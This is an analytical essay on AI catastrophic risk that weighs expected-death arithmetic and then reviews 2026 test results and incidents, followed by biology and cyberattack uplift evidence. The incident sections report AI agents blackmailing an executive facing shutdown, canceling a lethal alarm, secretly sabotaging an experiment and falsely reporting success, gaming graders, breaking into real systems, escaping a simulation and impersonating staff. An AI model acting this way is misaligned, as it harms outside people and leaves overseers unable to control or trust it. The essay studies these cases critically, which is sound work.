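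*The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) defines risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Hazard is the probability of the event, exposure is what the event could destroy, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage what is exposed. The table sets exposure at everyone alive and vulnerability at 100%. If an AI takeover would kill half of humanity, vulnerability would be 50%, and a 1% chance of that takeover would mean about 42 million expected deaths.

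This arithmetic gives enormous weight to the worst outcome. Forecaster B, from the earlier invented example, gave a 7% chance to a death toll between one million and 800 million, and a 0.1% chance to extinction. If the smaller disasters killed three million people on average, they would account for 210,000 expected deaths, while extinction would account for 8.3 million. Extinction would therefore contribute about 40 times as much to the total, even though B considers it 70 times less likely. B would also have the least evidence for that 0.1%, because there are past wars and epidemics to learn from but no past extinction by AI.

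### Pascal's mugging

Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. You don't believe him, but however small you think the chance is, he can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. Bostrom later wrote the story of the stranger. Critics say the small-probability view works the same way, with extinction in place of the reward.

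The comparison is strongest when people count future generations. In a May 2026 speech (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh complained that economists have said little about extinction, and cited an estimate that future people could outnumber past and present people by a billion billion to one. About 100 billion people have lived so far. On those numbers, a project with one chance in a hundred billion billion of preventing extinction would save a billion lives in expectation, so anyone with a far-fetched plan could use the same reasoning to demand funding.

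Some also doubt that the future is worth that much. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk matters more if the risk is already low, because surviving this century is worth more if humanity is likely to survive the following ones. Humanity would last five centuries on average with a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, compared with 100 centuries at a 1% risk. Someone who thinks the world is extremely dangerous can therefore claim astronomical stakes only by arguing that the danger will later fall.

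The mugging mostly disappears if we count only people alive now. At most 8.3 billion lives are then at stake, and a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of losing them all comes to almost zero expected deaths. Gowers's calculation counts only living people, so it doesn't depend on trillions of descendants.

The other common reply is that 1% is not a tiny probability. Roughly 100,000 commercial flights take off worldwide each day, so a 1% crash rate would mean 1,000 crashes a day. In 1976 the US government halted a swine flu vaccination campaign after finding about one extra case of a paralyzing illness per 100,000 people vaccinated. By these standards, a 1% chance of killing everyone is intolerably high.

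This reasoning addresses the objection that the probability is tiny, but not the objection that it is unsupported. Airlines and health agencies calculate their rates by counting crashes and illnesses. As Gold points out, nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. A person could pick 1% because it sounds cautious. If the true figure were one in ten million, the expected death toll would be 830, and road safety would deserve more attention.

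Doctors also accept risks above 1% in heart surgery when the alternative is worse. Whether building advanced AI is more like having heart surgery or boarding a plane depends on what would happen to people without it.

### The lives that AI might save

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put that question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Experts also expect American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid.

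The difference of 1.15 million deaths a year is between predictions for two kinds of world, and AI-designed drugs may not account for all of it. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would matter much in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are poor. Some thought AI would help more by reducing poverty. The superforecasters and the public expected a smaller difference than the experts did. The panel considered catastrophes in a separate survey, so these figures don't count anyone AI might kill.

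*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die every day, and all of us will die eventually unless something changes.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence cured aging, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy if

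(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any chance of extinction below about 97%. The first two rows below are Bostrom's, and the others apply his formula to smaller benefits.

| Average years left if the launch succeeds | Highest extinction risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% |
| 60 | 33.3% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 41 | 2.4% |

The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure, which is as speculative as any estimate of doom. Anyone who distrusts arguments for caution because they rely on huge stakes has the same reason to distrust this one. The formula also lets a small chance of living for centuries make up for a large chance of dying now, but Bostrom notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. When he adjusts the model to account for this reluctance, he finds that somewhat longer delays are best.

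Bostrom thinks it can be worth delaying the launch of AGI. In his basic model, if safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months when the initial risk is 20% and more than nine years when it is 50%. He favors moving quickly until AGI is technically possible, then perhaps pausing to test the actual system before deploying it widely. An earlier pause could backfire by pushing the work toward the military or less careful countries, or by letting computing power build up for a sudden leap later. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

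The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and Bostrom says in a note on the forum version that deciding on the best date would also require other important considerations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But concern for future generations doesn't automatically require zero risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching against the other dangers civilization faces while it waits, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity."

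These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save lives on balance. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. On the panel's forecast for three diseases, a year's delay in rapid progress would lead to around 1.15 million more deaths by 2050, so a cut of 0.014 points would be enough. The first threshold rests on a far too optimistic assumption about medicine and the second leaves out most causes of death, so the true threshold probably lies between them.

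### How much risk is enough?

Research and testing cost much less than delay. US regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a $10 billion safety program would be worthwhile if it saved 1,000 lives in expectation, which requires cutting extinction risk by only about 0.00001 percentage points. Even the person who guessed one in ten million should be willing to spend around $8 billion to remove the risk entirely, if that were possible.

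People who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore agree on what to do. If one person puts it at 2% and another at 20%, and both think a year's delay would halve it, both should favor the delay even at the highest price above. They need evidence that the risk is at least large enough to justify the cost, and some reason to think the precaution would reduce it, but they don't need to agree on a best guess.

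One way to get a lower bound on the risk is to choose a deliberately low probability for each step. Suppose there is at least a 10% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, at least a 10% chance that it then tries to take control, at least a 10% chance that it succeeds, and at least a 50% chance that everyone dies as a result. Multiplying these gives a risk of at least 0.05%, or about four million expected deaths. But each of these minimums needs evidence. If the chance that the system succeeds could be as low as one in a million, the lower bound falls to 0.0000005%, or about 40 expected deaths.

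## Would an advanced AI act against people? Evidence from tests and incidents

One step in that calculation, the 10% chance that a superintelligence would try to take control, is especially hard to support because nobody has a superintelligence to test. Researchers can instead test existing models in invented situations where harming someone would serve the model's goal. Since July 2026, they can also study cases where AI agents broke into real organizations that nobody had told them to attack.

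### Blackmail and a canceled alarm

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on "agentic misalignment," its term for an AI agent pursuing a motive of its own against the people it works for. The researchers put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude and Google's Gemini blackmailed the executive most often, 96% of the time, while Meta's Llama 4 did so 12% of the time, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*.

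In the most extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert called for help. The model could cancel it, but this ability was meant for drills and false alarms, and the instructions explicitly forbade misusing it. Most of the models were willing to cancel the alert anyway and leave him to die.

Anthropic's researchers called this setup "extremely contrived" (Nolan 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*), and the programmer Simon Willison called it "particularly contrived." A Lawfare article took the result much more seriously and concluded that current models have "virtually no hard red lines" when their survival or goals are at stake.

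That is a fair description of what most models did in this scenario, but it is too strong as a general claim. The scenario supplied a threat, a victim and an easy way to act, and a language model trained on thousands of thrillers may have just continued the story. An agent that acted out the same story with a real alarm system would be just as deadly. But such situations rarely arise with real alarm systems, so the rates don't measure how often a model would let someone die in ordinary use.

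Anthropic has since offered a similar explanation, that the behavior came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. If so, the models learned the behavior from that text and did not work out for themselves that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. The experiments would then be weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. They would still support Soares's point that developers don't get what they train for, since Anthropic didn't want its models to blackmail anyone.

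Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4, the model family in the original experiments, was the first that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The company has since changed its safety training, and every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has received a perfect score on the test, meaning no blackmail. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making this kind of repair. However, a perfect score on a famous test that a company has worked hard to pass is weak evidence of how its models would behave in situations nobody has thought of yet.

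### Looking for new failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations. In one scenario, the model is the main research agent on a project at an AI company. It has objected that an experiment would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead has overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

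Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run it disabled the crucial part, let the job continue for three hours and reported that everything had gone well. It disclosed this only when the project lead asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6 made one secret change. The other ten models made none in 200 runs. All ten sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

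Gemini's result is striking, but the scenario had a large part in it. The researchers were deliberately searching for failures, and they adjusted the details while testing mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They also wrote the objection themselves, so Gemini learned from the project's chat history that it had already protested. In 12 of the 20 runs Gemini remarked that it might be in a test. (Two of the five authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Google.)

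The clean results need similar caution. A model that secretly sabotaged one run in ten would have a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without sabotaging any.

*Gram* (2026), a broader study by Google researchers, found far lower rates in the company's own Gemini models. It put them through 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The researchers attributed many of these cases to "overeagerness," meaning that the models took role-playing too far or pushed too hard to finish the job. The result is compatible with the 11 out of 20 that Lynch and colleagues reported, because they picked a scenario that produced bad behavior, while *Gram* averaged over many scenarios. The average better describes everyday use, but the worst case matters more if one failure could be disastrous.

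The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, in which a model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and has chances to undermine safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the method and apply it to four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In later testing, the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6 and was more likely to misrepresent its reasoning in its output. Opus 4.7 did not seem to do either. The institute warns that even good results can't show that a model will never undermine safety work, because the tests cover only some situations and the model may know it is being tested.

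A milder version of the blackmail scenario has happened outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Lynch and colleagues call it a "real-world warning sign." One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can try to coerce someone over something as trivial as a rejected contribution.

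### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 OpenAI gave many agents a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from the internet and from one another, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The set had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were impossible.

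Stuck agents found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model.

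The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the secret codes by cheating, but they believed the grader would check how they had found the codes. OpenAI's grader didn't make that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Some agents noted that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky," then added, "Yet goal solution."

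OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and partly blames the company's own training. A training run that contributed to the model rewarded attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system, and these attempts became more common during the run. The agents also rarely gave up, even on exercises that looked impossible, and tended to adopt goals from one another without enough suspicion.

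The outside investigators give a similar account. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained output that agents had faked for the grader, though only in small trials. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the investigation that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans." The investigators had just six days at OpenAI's offices and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report, although they say it made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions.

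Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret," according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Claude's mistaken simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. Each time, the model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But an outside partner had set up the exercises wrongly, and the internet connection was real.

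Claude Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It uploaded malicious software to a public code library used by programmers worldwide, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies scanning for harmful software. One of them exposed its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, realized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its target was real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

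In July Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September the company had changed its mind, and in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* it admits that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had edited the Mythos 5 transcript at various points to see what would change the model's behavior.

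| What the researchers did | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Showed it each piece of evidence on its own | Judged 79% of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1% during the incident |
| Added signs that the internet was real | Admitted the possibility more often, but attacked about as often |
| Stated outright that the target was on the public internet | Never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it |
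| Reminded it of the limits of the task just before it acted | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Gave the same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |

These results make it hard to believe that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. It could recognize the evidence but interpreted it in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and says the models were also reckless, but it found no attempt to coordinate with other agents, hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

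The security writer Pierluigi Paganini was less forgiving. In *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (2026), he saw "a worrying mix of flawed reasoning, harmful actions and weak safeguards." There are other reasons to be wary of Anthropic's account. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four serious cases, but it used Claude to review the suspicious ones, and its first, smaller search had missed one of the four. A faulty internet setup also can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

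Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true. The 30% figure could therefore overstate how often they would attack a real target, or it could reflect the same habit of assuming that nothing is real.

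### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's Gemini 4 Argon produced both the most reassuring test result of the autumn and one of the worst incidents.

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, which is reassuring. In rare cases during training, though, it did try to game its grading. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains how Google tested earlier models. Researchers gave a model ordinary coding work in the company's real safety-research software, where it had a chance to weaken a safeguard, such as the monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Taking that chance would suggest the model was trying to escape supervision, because its assigned work gave it no reason to weaken the safeguard.

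In November, a company called Trajectory Labs tested Argon by telling about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics questions that didn't exist, and never to stop or give up. The agents targeted the real website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark, and tried to get administrators' passwords. In three hours they sent Epoch AI's staff 487 messages, some while posing as employees. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), reports that Trajectory Labs then moved the test to a private copy of the website, but some agents noticed this and got back to the real one.

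Mythos 5 had at least claimed to be in a simulation, whereas these Argon agents knew they had been given a simulation and left it for the real target. Their instructions partly explain this, since "never give up" is a terrible instruction for an agent with an impossible task. But customers will give agents careless instructions too, and nobody had told these agents to impersonate anyone.

Argon's two results are compatible. In Google's tests, Argon had a chance to misbehave but didn't take it, and misbehaving wouldn't have helped with its work. In the Trajectory Labs test, misbehaving looked like the only way to finish the job. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also fit this pattern, which suggests that existing agents become dangerous mainly when breaking the rules would help them complete a task.

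### Could existing systems escape control?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They were judging the systems' abilities rather than what the systems might try to do, so their conclusion offers no assurance that a more capable system would leave people in charge.

The evidence behind the judgment has quickly become dated. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed over the summer, Claude worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a stretch. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how difficult a task is and the second how long the AI kept going. Bengio and colleagues also warned that models increasingly recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous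 abilities could go unnoticed before release.

The break-ins show that loss of control is no longer a purely theoretical problem, but they don't overturn the conclusion. OpenAI stopped the agents and locked away the model that had driven the attack. The public software library removed Mythos 5's malicious upload within an hour. Losing control of some agents for several days is far from a situation in which nobody can ever correct or stop them.

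### Which view does the evidence favor?

Much of this evidence is what both sides would have expected, so it shouldn't change many minds.

- **Good behavior in tests:** Optimists expect it because they think training works. Pessimists expect it because training teaches models to look good, and because a capable system with aims of its own would behave well until misbehaving paid off.
- **Reckless cheating on impossible tasks:** Pessimists see a system that has learned to want the wrong thing. Optimists see a system that did what its training rewarded, and they would change the rewards.
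- **Better scores for newer models:** To optimists this shows that developers can fix problems. Pessimists reply that the models may have become better at recognizing tests.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an incident like the Hugging Face attack was 90% likely by now if the pessimistic view is right and 80% likely if the optimistic view is right. Someone who had given each view a 50% chance should raise the pessimistic view only to 53% after the incident. The incident would be much stronger evidence against the claim that nothing of the kind could happen.

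According to OpenAI, some agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped thinking about their own exercises and started collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts this, because passwords and access are useful for many goals. Other agents deliberately ended their own runs to give the rest information about the grader, so they had no instinct for survival and treated staying in operation as a means to an end. This also fits the theory, which never required such an instinct, but it counts against the popular picture of a machine that will do anything to avoid being switched off.

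The optimists can point out that Mythos 5 usually stopped when it had just been reminded of its limits, and that it abandoned its original plan when it learned for certain that the target was real. A system determined to take over would have no reason to do either, unless it was pretending. But the effect of a reminder wore off within a few steps, and Mythos 5 often put its task ahead of the instruction.

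None of the incidents shows hostility. The agents caused harm as a by-product of trying to pass a test. But an AI could kill people without being hostile, which is what MIRI fears a superintelligence would do. For example, an agent that ran a water-treatment plant as recklessly as Mythos 5 acted in its exercise could cause deaths without meaning to.

But the incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence for deadly accidents than for a takeover, so they should raise estimates of serious accidents more than estimates of extinction. They are direct evidence that agents will cause damage to complete an assignment, which is all that a deadly accident requires. A takeover requires agents that keep pursuing some aim when their assignment is over or gives them no reason to, and that hide this from people. The closest example is Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage, but the researchers had written the motive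 into that scenario.

We can't safely assume that a superintelligence would behave as current models do, whether well or badly. It would be reassuring if each generation of models behaved better than the last in new tests that the models couldn't tell from real use. So far the trend is mixed. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined in its models, but Mythos 5, one of its most capable, was much worse than the rest. At OpenAI, unauthorized communication between agents increased during training.

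## Could AI cause deaths in the millions? Biology, cyberattack and war

An AI willing to harm people, or working for someone who was, would still need a way to kill them. Few kinds of events have killed a million people within a few years.

| Event | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | About 50 million (estimates run from 17 million to 100 million) |
| Second World War | 70–85 million |
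| Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021 | About 15 million |
| Nuclear war between India and Pakistan with 100 warheads (model) | 27 million from explosions and fires, about 255 million from famine |
| Nuclear war between the US and Russia (model) | 360 million from explosions and fires, more than 5 billion from famine |

The Covid figure is the World Health Organization's estimate of deaths above the normal number, which is nearly three times what governments reported. The nuclear estimates come from Lili Xia and colleagues, who modeled in 2022 how soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier calculated that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the estimates of famine deaths are far less certain than the estimates of deaths from the explosions.

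Nearly every event that has killed millions of people was an epidemic, a war or a famine. The worst chemical accident in history, at Bhopal in India in 1984, killed thousands.

The 1918 influenza and the Second World War each killed about 3% of the people then alive. The last event that might have killed a tenth of humanity was the Black Death in the 14th century. AI would only have to start or worsen a kind of event that happened several times in the 20th century to kill a million people, but to kill 800 million, about a tenth of the people alive today, it would have to cause something proportionally worse than anything in the past 600 years.

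### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the other help available. Written tests suggest that the uplift in biology is large.

In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, released that spring, scored 44%.

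A model's score doesn't show whether a beginner could use its knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of written tasks relevant to biological security. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the sets had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

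*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical work, from a randomized trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to complete tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They got safety training and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had made them.

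Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did do better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and took about six days less. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

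Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give ordinary students a virologist's skills, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

### Why the results differ

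Experts write the questions in most written tests, so each question already contains the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask and judge whether the answer makes sense. In the trial, models often recommended the wrong materials for the hardest task. Participants with AI sent in their first orders sooner than those without it, but their orders were no more likely to be correct.

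Some of the skill is also manual and visual. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because videos can show what text can't. Between weeks two and eight, the people with AI came to think it less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Poor use of the models may explain part of the gap. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. But the people who used AI most were no better at growing cells than those who used it least, so more practice with chatbots might not have changed the result.

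The written tests and the trial are compatible because AI has made expert knowledge of biology much easier to get, but that knowledge wasn't what most beginners lacked in 2025. In the earlier invented calculation about would-be attackers, the column where AI helps only with planning fits these results better than the column where it removes the main barrier.

The trial could overstate or understate the risk of a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to put the steps together, whereas a real attacker would have to do everything without attracting attention. But an attacker could also spend years on the project, recruit someone with experience and keep trying after most students would have given up. The average student's performance is a poor guide to what the most capable person in a million could do. Five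 people in the trial completed the core tasks with no AI at all, so a shortage of laboratory skill can't be the only thing preventing attacks.

The models used in the trial are also a year and a half old. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that helped fund the trial, describes increasingly automated laboratory work and specialized AI models for biology. A beginner's clumsiness matters less if a machine does the handling. Repeating the trial with current models and automated equipment would be more useful than further written tests.

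### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biological security, along with 22 superforecasters, how much AI might add to the risk of an epidemic. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports these medians for the experts:

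| Situation | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5% a year, which would add up to about 14% over a decade.

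The laboratory trial is a reason to take them less literally. The experts treated a high score on the written test as a sign that AI could help people carry out an attack, and the trial suggests this sign is weak. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists among them were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%.

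Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to suppose that a later trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. They expected the actual success rate with AI to be about 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

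The figures of 0.2% and 1.5% don't measure exactly the same thing, because Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Both surveys asked about outbreaks that people cause, including laboratory accidents, so neither figure is a forecast of terrorism alone. Both also used a threshold of 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the number in a mass-death event. Some epidemics that killed 100,000 people would end before killing a million, but Righetti's central estimate for a deliberate epidemic that took off was 2.5 million deaths, so many would probably reach a million.

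Righetti was also a senior author on the laboratory trial. His estimate of a sevenfold rise in risk assumes that AI enables many more people to do the laboratory work, but the trial found no sign that mid-2025 models could enable this. His figure of 1% a year is therefore best read as the risk if AI becomes that helpful.

The forecast for safeguards also depends on conditions. One measure the experts considered was a rule that developers keep the weights of the most advanced models private. The best open-weight models now trail the closed ones by months, so a dangerous ability might spread before governments agreed on the rule. Checks on orders of genetic material avoid this problem because they work the same way whichever model the customer used.

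### From hacked networks to deaths

Hacking has no equivalent of the clumsy hands in a biology laboratory, because the work takes place on computers from beginning to end.

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken through Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weakness deliberately planted for a model to find. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

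GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models made hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in these tests before. As recently as April, the best any model had done was beat a small, weakly defended network, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

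The institute had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the public would find it harder to get the same help. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the test doesn't show that anyone can use the public version to break into a real company. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and the model solved none of the challenges in the most difficult category (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

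There is less evidence about attacks on the systems that run power stations, water plants and hospitals, which could kill people, than about attacks on company networks. Another of the institute's simulations, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. A version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat it, in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

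Criminals are already using AI agents. In early November the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of the flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. None of the weaknesses involved was new; the attacks were mostly becoming faster, cheaper and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

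Very few deaths have been traced to cyberattacks. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays, against a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients in total on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Nobody has shown that a single cyberattack killed 50 people, the lowest threshold on the ladder of outcomes.

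Cyberattacks on power grids have done little lasting damage so far. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within six hours, largely by working the switches by hand.

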